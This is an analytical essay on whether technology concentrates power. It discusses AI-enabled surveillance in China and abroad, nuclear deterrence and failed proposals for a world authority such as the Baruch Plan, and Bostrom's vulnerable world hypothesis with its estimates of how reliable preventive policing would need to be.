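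A government that can read everything may still not know how to use it. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known version of this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), during a long debate over whether a socialist state could plan an economy. He pointed out that much of the knowledge needed to run an economy concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room in its hold. Nobody has all of it, and much of it is out of date by the time a report reaches the capital.

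Hayek argued that markets work without anyone collecting all the relevant information in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know that a mine has closed, and no official has to work out who can most easily switch to another metal. His argument was about economic planning, but it applies to any central authority that wants to direct people in detail.

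The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could turn the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, their concentration of information and decisions in one place, into a decisive advantage. He described democracy and dictatorship as two ways to process data, with democracies spreading information and decisions among many people and dictatorships centralising them. Twentieth-century technology could not process everything at the centre quickly enough, which Harari gave as one reason why the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. Machine learning improves with more data, so a state that puts a billion people's records into one database could have better algorithms than one that respects privacy.

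Harari's argument is about the amount of information, but Hayek also argued that much useful knowledge is never put into words. A shopkeeper may know which customers will pay their debts without being able to explain how. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) address both parts of the problem in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, using an economic model of who should control an asset.

In their model, contracts cannot cover everything, so people put more effort into learning about something they control. A café chain therefore has reason to leave decisions to the local manager, who knows the neighbourhood and would stop learning about it if headquarters decided everything. AI changes this because it can record what the manager knows in a form that headquarters can own and use, and because it lets headquarters process far more of such knowledge at once. Central control gains most where combining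 records from different places makes them more valuable.

To illustrate this last condition, suppose that a motivated manager adds 5 a year to each café's earnings, that comparing any two cafés' records centrally adds 1, and that the chain must choose between the two arrangements. With ten cafés, managers add 50 and the 45 comparisons add 45, so local control is better. With twenty cafés, managers add 100 and the 190 comparisons add 190, so central control is better. But machine-learning models usually gain less and less from additional data. If headquarters learned nothing new after the first 45 comparisons, local control would be better even with twenty cafés, by 100 to 45. The gains from Harari's database of a billion people may level off in the same way.

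Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions, and warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power. They also describe conditions that could favour decentralisation.

The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks the opposite result is just as possible. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that a franchise's most valuable unwritten knowledge, such as knowledge of marketing and supply chains, is often at headquarters, while the local café follows a manual. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, the café owner may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it, and survey figures showing that 40% of working-age American adults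 were using generative AI by late 2024. His argument depends on AI remaining widely available from several competing suppliers. Even then, such independence can be incomplete. In one of his examples, small merchants on Amazon's marketplace make their own business decisions, but Amazon sets the terms on which they trade.

### Data from frightened people

A central authority also depends on people telling it the truth. In the famine that struck China in 1959, local officials had reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports. A machine-learning system trained on the same reports would also have overestimated the country's food supply.

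*Spirals of Delusion*, by the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), disputes the view that AI favours dictators. In democracies, leaders learn from elections, courts and newspapers when a policy is failing. Autocracies suppress many of these signals, and a ruler may hope that AI can replace them. But the AI is trained on data distorted by censorship and fear, so it can confirm what the ruler believes and make the next mistake worse.

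*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* describes a similar spiral that does not depend on computers. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes the consequences of losing power worse. The dictator therefore values loyalty in subordinates above competence, and incompetent subordinates make bad decisions more likely. Better data would not help much if nobody competent is left to interpret it, or if those who can interpret it are afraid to speak.

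The reply is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Satellites can measure a wheat field without relying on reports from local party officials, so AI could well protect a ruler from another false harvest report. Opinions are harder to measure because people who know they are being watched have good reason to hide them. Ignorance also does not necessarily weaken a ruler's hold on power. The Chinese Communist Party survived the famine, and the people harmed by its mistake were mostly peasants.

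### Facial recognition and unrest in China

A state that cannot tell what people think may still be able to stop them from acting. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this with data on unrest and police purchases of facial-recognition AI across China. Their unrest data covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database built on news reports. They also searched almost three million government procurement contracts for awards to any of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 for public security.

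They first asked whether unrest led local police to buy more AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Fast-growing cities might have had more unrest and more AI purchases, so the researchers also used the weather. When people elsewhere in China are protesting, a thunderstorm may determine whether a particular city has a protest, but it has no obvious connection to the police budget. Unrest traced to the weather was followed by a larger increase in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks.

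Next they tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Because police buy the most AI where they expect the most trouble, the researchers compared how cities with different amounts of police AI responded to weather that usually encourages unrest. In a city with an average amount, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. In a city with one standard deviation more police AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought a lot of both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half, but cameras alone made no difference.

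Unlike the weather, a city's stock of AI is not close to random, and police forces that bought more of it may also have improved in other ways, for instance by recruiting informers. Beraja and colleagues checked several such possibilities. AI that hospitals, schools and other agencies had bought had no clear effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that well-run cities simply had both more technology and fewer protests. Allowing for earlier police hiring hardly changed the result. The main estimate is still borderline, passing the usual 5% test of statistical significance in some versions of the analysis and only a 10% test in others. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, though results were similar for each type.

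The police contracts also benefited the firms. Two years after its first contract from a police force in a restive area, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and many of these were for commercial customers. The firm was also about three times as likely to start exporting. The result is a loop in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's spending improves the AI. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They also say the loop is not inevitable, because autocrats can ruin innovators, for example by seizing their property.

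### Surveillance abroad and its limits

Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected data on the global trade in surveillance AI for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025) and found that China exports substantially more than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI, and they are especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home. These purchases coincide with a broader decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions.

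That timing does not show that the imports caused the decline, because a government that has decided to crush its opponents may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year. The finding is most worrying for weak democracies, where a government may want more control than it can yet exercise and the technology could provide it.

Elsewhere the record of AI surveillance is mixed. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (April 2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system for predicting who is dangerous forces its owner to choose between accusing many innocent people, who then have a grievance, and making the system less sensitive, so that it misses real opponents.

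Because active dissidents are rare, even an accurate surveillance system can flag more innocent people than dissidents. If ten people in a million are real threats and the system is right 99% of the time, it will find nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible. No system will be perfect, but false alarms are less of an obstacle than they suggest. A system that wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 would produce only about 100 false alarms. Adding a second check that is also right 99% of the time would have the same effect, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Language models could do much of this checking, which used to need human analysts. A ruler whom nobody can remove may also be willing to arrest 100 innocent people to catch ten opponents.

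The argument that people adapt is stronger. During the pandemic, Chinese cities gave residents a health code on their phones, and a red code could confine them to their homes. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. This was a powerful form of control, but it also showed people that officials could use the codes for political purposes. That November, protesters against the lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censorship filters no words to detect. The government lifted most of its restrictions within weeks, then detained some of the protesters.

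Censorship in China now also covers AI systems. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe rules requiring large platforms to register algorithms that could influence public opinion and to report changes to them. Generative AI services must verify their users' identities and have people review politically sensitive functions. The state could impose these rules because it already licensed and inspected the companies and could shut them down.

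These findings conflict less than they appear to. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people whose faces are already on file, which is what the Chinese police were buying it to do. It is worse at picking out future rebels from a whole population. *AI-tocracy* measured local unrest up to 2020, before the nationwide protests of 2022, and a system that can prevent many small protests may still fail to stop a large one.

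The philosopher Chris Bertram fears that this will change. In *Into the darkness?* (2026), he imagines AI that reads every conversation as it happens and sends the police before a plot can form. It might even detect fugitives in a basement from the building's energy use. His fear is reasonable where the state can get the data. The encryption dispute is partly about whether it can, though encrypting messages would not hide a building's energy use.

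In most of these cases the technology served a state that was already able and willing to use it. The Communist Party had governed China for more than sixty years before its police bought facial recognition, and they bought it in response to unrest. But the estimates from Chinese cities suggest that the technology can also increase a state's existing power. Iran's government still needed older methods after it installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. Women continued to defy the code, and in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

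## Nuclear weapons and the world government that was not formed

A government with enough police can stop its subjects from fighting one another, but nobody can stop governments from fighting one another. Hobbes recognized this in *Leviathan*, where he compares kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. The weapons are the forts and guns on their frontiers, and the eyes are the spies they keep in each other's countries. By his definition this is war, yet he never advised kings to submit to a common ruler. His reason, given in chapter 13, is that kings protect their subjects' work by standing guard in this way, so their rivalry does not bring the misery of life without a ruler. A farmer whose king is on bad terms with the king next door can still plant a field, sell the harvest and take a dishonest buyer to court.

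*Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (Hedley Bull, 1981) adds that people form states partly to resist outsiders, and humanity as a whole has no outsiders. States are also less vulnerable than people. Bull cites Spinoza, who observed that a person has to sleep every day while a state can always keep watch, and Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who held that wars consist of many blows and that a beaten country may recover. States are not equally vulnerable, either. The weakest person may be able to kill the strongest, but no small duchy of Hobbes's time could have destroyed France.

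Later philosophers considered a power above states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* recounts. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that Europe's princes form a permanent federation and jointly attack any member who defied its rulings. Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational, but believed that only a revolution could bring it about, and that this might do more harm than the federation would prevent. Kant feared that a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, so he settled for a federation of republics that kept their sovereignty. Campbell Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, explains that a world tyranny would be worse than a national one because no foreign state could overthrow it or shelter its opponents.

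### The argument that a world government must come

In *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that anarchy among nations was tolerable because nations lacked the equality Hobbes found among individuals (quoted in *Continuity of Political Philosophy*). Nuclear weapons bring that equality closer. A poor country with a few dozen warheads on long-range missiles can kill millions of people in a rich one within an hour, and the rich one has no reliable defence. By the 1980s several writers had concluded that Hobbes's reasoning now applied to states, and Gregory Kavka named this the Nuclear World Government Argument in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). In *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022), Sætra goes further and argues that if only the safety of individuals matters, as Hobbes thought, then states have no value of their own, and people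 should replace them with a larger unit if it would offer better protection.

Bull was not persuaded, pointing out that nuclear weapons had not made all states equally vulnerable and that fear had kept the nuclear powers in their gladiators' posture instead of driving them to seek a way out. Hobbes's test supports Bull up to a point, since people have farmed, built and traded more since 1945 than ever before. Nuclear weapons weaken Hobbes's reason only by creating the chance of a war that would end all this.

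The claim that a world government is inevitable needs more than this chance. Its premises are roughly as follows:

1. States with nuclear weapons and no common power above them will eventually destroy each other.
2. Only a world government can prevent this.
3. States would rather give up their sovereignty than be destroyed.
4. States will act on that preference in time.

If all four are true, states will form a world government.

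Kenneth Waltz, an influential international relations theorist, rejected premise 1. Diskaya reports in *Kenneth Waltz's Thermonuclear Dilemma* that Waltz thought leaders may gamble on a war they are unsure of winning, but not on one they are unsure of surviving. He even expected more nuclear states to mean more peace. Craig replies that a faulty warning system or a panicking leader could start a war that nobody wanted. But a lasting risk does not make war certain if it keeps falling fast enough. At a steady 1% a year, the chance of war is 63% over a century and 99% over five centuries. If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total chance never reaches 20%. Premise 1 therefore assumes that states without a common power cannot keep reducing the risk.

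Premise 2 leaves out the wars that a world government might cause. In *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear*, Pavković (2015) discusses the worry that hurried unification would lead to endless attempts to secede. A civil war in which both sides had seized nuclear weapons could be as bad as a war between states. Premise 2 also fails if some form of mutual restraint would work.

Governments never face the choice in Premise 3 between losing sovereignty and being destroyed. Joining a world government would certainly end their sovereignty at once, while destruction is only possible and may come long after the present leaders have left office. An American in 1946 could reasonably have preferred a small yearly risk of war to sharing a government with Stalin.

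Even if every state preferred a world government, premise 4 could fail because none of them would disarm first.

Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a struggle for recognition leads to a world state, whether or not governments weigh these risks. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* lists four features of a world state in Wendt's sense: a monopoly of force, the world's nations' acceptance of that monopoly as legitimate, the authority to make and enforce law, and the ability to act as one body. In Wendt's account, peoples want others to respect them as independent, and weaker ones cannot count on this while a great power is free to attack them. Each looser arrangement, including collective security, is therefore unstable, and wars only speed up the move to a world state. That state could leave local culture and politics largely alone.

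Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022, fits this account well, but Luxembourg does not, because it has been safe and fully recognised for eighty years without a world state. Wendt also has to assume that no war will be bad enough to stop the process, and nuclear weapons make that assumption doubtful.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the United States formally proposed a world authority over the bomb, in a plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to a new United Nations commission. The plan built on a report that the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal had overseen.

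*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous use of atomic energy, starting with uranium ore. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, and it would license and inspect harmless activities such as running small research reactors. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that this would have made cheating easier to prove, because a country would have broken the rules merely by having its own enrichment plant. The Authority's plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world, limiting what any one country could seize.

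Baruch warned that a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months. He therefore wanted swift punishment, and he insisted that no great power should be able to use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the whole system was working. The Authority would have had almost sovereign power over nuclear technology but no say over ordinary armies, taxes or laws, so it would have fallen well short of a world government.

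The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing to ban the weapons first. The order mattered because, under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Gromyko also objected to losing the veto. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces his argument that unanimity among the five great powers was the basis of the Security Council's work. His superior, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the American plan a device for keeping the US monopoly. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection that November, but it placed the inspectors within the Security Council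 system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Time's *Atomic Age* reported that some of America's friends, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, had also expressed displeasure at American inflexibility. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the vote effectively ended it.

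Stalin would probably have refused any version of the plan. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Craig argues that American leaders were no more willing. After Soviet atomic spies were discovered, they would not risk handing over their bombs while Moscow secretly built its own, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99% guarantee inadequate. On this view, Baruch's terms served mainly to put the blame on Moscow. Albert Einstein, in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), also complained that the United States had attached conditions to its offer that the Soviet Union was determined not to accept.

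This was Hobbes's problem of who keeps an agreement first. The atomic bomb strengthened the case for a common power, but it also made it more dangerous to take the first step towards one.

### Russell's proposals

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had already sketched a similar authority in *The Atomic Bomb* (1945), an article he was writing when he heard about the bombing of Nagasaki. He wanted an international body with the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium, and enough soldiers to guard both. He expected neither the United States nor the Soviet Union to agree. His second choice was for the Americans to use their temporary superiority to disarm every country that would not join them in a close alliance. He thought this might take one or two short wars. That October he wrote that he would rather see the United States conquer the world than several independent great powers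 continue (*Russell's View of Life Without World Government*).

Russell did not think a ban would be enough. In a lecture reported by The Spectator (1947), he accepted that inspectors might stop countries from making atomic bombs in peacetime, but asked what would stop them once a war had begun. He proposed a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons.

Scholars still dispute whether Russell advocated a preventive war. Perkins (1994) describes his policy as conditional, in that the West should attack the Soviet Union unless it accepted international control under threat of war. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that the threat was meant to prevent war and that Russell later misdescribed his own position. The Spectator (1996) recalls that when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war, he answered,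 "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it". Threatening war conditionally is different from advocating preventive war, but the threat has little force unless the person making it is prepared to go to war.

Russell's second choice is consistent with Hobbes, who accepted sovereigns by conquest as well as by agreement. Bull points out that Hobbes's theory gives people no good reason to resist a conqueror who could rule the whole world and protect them. The Americans probably could not have carried out such a conquest quickly. The historian David Rosenberg found that they had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, while the Soviet army was the strongest in Europe. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. After both sides had hydrogen bombs, Russell gave up the threat and turned first to mediation by neutral countries and later to mass protest.

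Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join, starting without it if it refused, and letting it join later. This plan did not involve threatening war, but Soviet leaders would probably have seen a world government of all the other countries as an alliance against them.

### Deterrence and the treaties

No common power emerged, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Governments mainly credit deterrence. Each side keeps some weapons where an attacker cannot destroy them all, especially in submarines, so striking first would not protect the attacker from retaliation. This removes most of the first-strike advantage that drives Hobbes's frightened neighbours to attack.

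The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the two superpowers close to war, and they began to agree on limits soon afterwards. Several of those agreements have since lapsed.

| Agreement | What it does or did | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Bans nuclear tests except underground | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Limits the number of nuclear states | In force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
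| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Limited defences against missiles | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of medium range | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Would ban all nuclear tests | Never came into force, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 |
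| New START (2010) | Limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired in February 2026 without a replacement |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest thing to a world rule on nuclear weapons. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and received access to civilian nuclear technology in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their materials and plants but, unlike Baruch's Authority, leaves the plants under national control.

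In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or more countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. Many never wanted one, and others relied on an American promise to defend them.

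The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is now about 12,000, including retired warheads awaiting dismantling. Russia and the United States own nearly nine-tenths of them. They made these cuts without a common power to force them, which is strong evidence that rivals can restrain each other. But most of the cuts came as the Cold War was ending or after it ended, when the rivalry had eased, and the remaining weapons could still destroy both countries. China, which has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its arsenal, now has more than 600 warheads and is adding more.

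### Deudney's alternative to a world state

The political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees with the Hobbesians that nuclear anarchy is too dangerous to last, but he disagrees that a world state is the remedy. *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney 2016) sets out the argument of his book *Bounding Power* (2007) in three steps.

"Violence interdependence" is Deudney's term for the degree to which people are within reach of one another's weapons. It was once intense only among near neighbours, but nuclear weapons have made it intense everywhere. Deudney therefore expects either a catastrophic war or some form of authoritative world government.

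He then argues that the same weapons prevent conquest, the usual way to form a larger state. Qin could conquer its rivals, but a country with nuclear missiles can destroy an invader even if it could never defeat that invader in battle. States have also merged to resist a common enemy, but the world as a whole has none.

Deudney concludes that states could form a world government without creating a world state. They could leave anarchy through mutual restraint, which he calls "negarchy". They would cut their arsenals, make the remaining weapons slower to use, and divide control over them. A global agency might, for example, hold part of each country's launch codes and release it only under agreed conditions. One of his models is the early United States, whose member states gave up the right to fight each other without creating a king. That union lasted more than seventy years before it broke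 down in civil war.

According to Craig's 2008 essay, Deudney also expects a world republic to be less prone to tyranny than a nation state, because it could not use a foreign threat to justify conscription or martial law. But rulers also use internal enemies to justify repression, and a world government could still have those.

In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig objects that the Americans would dominate such institutions in practice, so illiberal nuclear powers would refuse to join, as Stalin did. He also argues that only a world state with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could stop a great power that broke the rules. But Russia and China would have even more to fear from an authority that held every nuclear weapon, and Craig concedes that they would refuse one that a single country dominated. Distrust is an obstacle to both plans, but mutual restraint has an advantage over a world state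 because states can try it in small steps and stop if the other side cheats, as the arms treaties showed.

Deudney does not promise that it will work. In 2016 he thought nuclear use was becoming more likely. He had once hoped the shock of it would bring reform, but by then he feared it might lead to more arms racing and further use. Two of the main treaties have ended since then.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

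Defenders of deterrence can point to its record. The table shows how narrowly we can estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war from that record, assuming the risk is the same every year.

| Yearly risk | Chance of eighty years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war are good evidence against an annual risk as high as 5%. They aren't enough to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, because neither would make such a record surprising. Yet at 1% a year, a nuclear war in the next century is more likely than not, while at 0.1% it is unlikely.

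The risk of nuclear war has also changed from year to year, so a calm decade is weak evidence of the risk during a crisis. Nobody would be studying the record if a war had ended civilisation, so survivors would see a reassuring record even if the risk had been high.

Near misses provide some further evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. The human check worked, but Petrov was partly guessing, and another officer might have reported an attack.

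### Who can give the order

The bomb spread the power to destroy among states but concentrated it inside each nuclear state. Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), distinguished technologies that merely suit a certain kind of politics from those that require it, and gave the atomic bomb as a clear case of one that requires authoritarian control. He argued that something so lethal needs a rigid chain of command that shuts out every unpredictable influence. He added that democracies have to try to keep this way of running things from spreading to the rest of public life.

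In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. This rule began as a check on the generals. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. Today a president can order a launch without consulting advisers or getting the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary. The president reads out a code to prove their identity, the Pentagon sends the order, and crews can fire land-based missiles within minutes. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but they would have very little time to decide whether it was legal.

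The usual justification is that the decision must be made quickly. A missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner. A president who wanted to launch the land-based missiles before an attack destroyed them might therefore have ten minutes or less to decide.

This supports only part of Winner's claim. Any country with a bomb has to prevent almost everyone from using it, but it need not give the decision to one person. India assigns it to a political council that the prime minister chairs. How quickly a country must decide also depends on the weapons it chooses. Submarines can retaliate hours or days after an attack, which leaves time for several people to confer. If states slowed their forces down as Deudney proposes, they could share authority over them more safely.

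For those few minutes, one person can decide for everybody whether to launch nuclear weapons, and voters cannot remove that person in time. So far this concentration of power has not spread to the rest of government, as Winner feared it would. The United States, Britain and France have had the bomb for more than sixty years and still hold elections that governments lose, while the Soviet Union and China were dictatorships before they built theirs.

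Since 2016 some members of Congress have proposed a law that would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The law would not slow the response to a nuclear attack, so the argument from speed does not apply to it. Opponents reply that it would weaken the threats that America's allies rely on, and Congress has not passed it.

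## Weapons that anyone could make: the vulnerable world hypothesis

Deterrence can work among the nine governments that have nuclear weapons, because they have cities to lose and can usually find out who attacked them. It would not work against someone who wanted to destroy a city and did not mind dying. Such people have never had a nuclear weapon, largely because the plutonium or enriched uranium it needs is hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make.

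### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and on it thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines Szilard also realising that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Physics rules this out, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1933.

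Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret further. If he had convinced President Roosevelt, and the government had closed every university physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why until some of them guessed. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery themselves. No government could have collected all the glass, metal and batteries.

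In Bostrom's optimistic version of what follows, people blow up many cities, and governments then enforce a ban on the materials with informers, raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, societies break up and fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb. The danger returns when their descendants relearn how to make glass and electricity.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no technology can be un-invented. He thinks people have avoided a black ball through luck, because they have not been especially careful about what they invent.

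### The hypothesis and its remedy

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for *preventive policing*, meaning surveillance and interception good enough to stop a crime before it happens. They cannot reliably prevent even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
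2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, though still far short of extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to justify drastic political change.

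He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives can cause it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong reason to use weapons of mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each profit from doing a little damage | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of three |
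| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 2a resembles the situation of Hobbes's frightened neighbours. Type 1 depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage a single success does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, one success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

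Bostrom considers several less drastic remedies. Halting all technological progress would, in his view, itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up defences. Secrecy works only until others rediscover the secret, and materials can't be controlled if they are already widely available.

Reducing the number of would-be destroyers lowers the risk surprisingly little. If the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, and is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges, halving the number of destroyers lowers the risk by only about 7.5 percentage points. This is because a halving spans about three-tenths of one tenfold range on a logarithmic scale. Bostrom's own estimate is 5% to 10%.

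He concludes that general protection would require both extremely effective preventive policing to deal with individuals and strong global governance to deal with states. A disease that one person could release might require both, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says that it gives a reason in favour of mass surveillance and world government, roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true, but he leaves it to others to weigh that reason against the dangers. His argument is Hobbesian, but it does not imply that concentrated power is inevitable, since he worries that states will fail to build the necessary powers in time.

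### How reliable would the police have to be?

Bostrom thinks it is plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city and could not be deterred. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. The table shows what share of attempts police would have to stop to keep expected deaths below his threshold if each of these people tried once.

| Deaths per successful attack | Successes that would kill 1.2 billion | Share of attempts police must stop |
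|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | More than 85% |
| 10 million | 120 | More than 98.5% |
| 100 million | 12 | More than 99.85% |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | More than 99.9875% |

Even the last figure is too lenient. If police let through one attack on average, the chance that none succeeds is 37%. To have a 99% chance of stopping every attack, they could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. People who fail may also try again.

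The result depends heavily on how many people would try to use such a weapon, which nobody has measured. If only one person in 100 million would try, there would be 80 attempts, and police would have to stop over 98.75% of them to expect less than one success. The number is probably not zero, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

To illustrate what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI reviews the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. China's current surveillance falls far short of this.

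Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover everyone for less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion, or 0.95% of the IMF's figure for world output in 2025, so his arithmetic is right, but the $140 is an assumption about future prices. Paying one officer $14,000 a year for every hundred people would use up the whole budget, so software would have to do almost all the monitoring.

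A state could also wait to build a surveillance system until a specific danger appeared. Bostrom doubts that this would work, because the system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to activate it fully.

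### Is the danger growing, and could inventors keep up with it?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for one and found no strong evidence of it. An index of weapon lethality rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon is about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and heavier weapons need large support teams.

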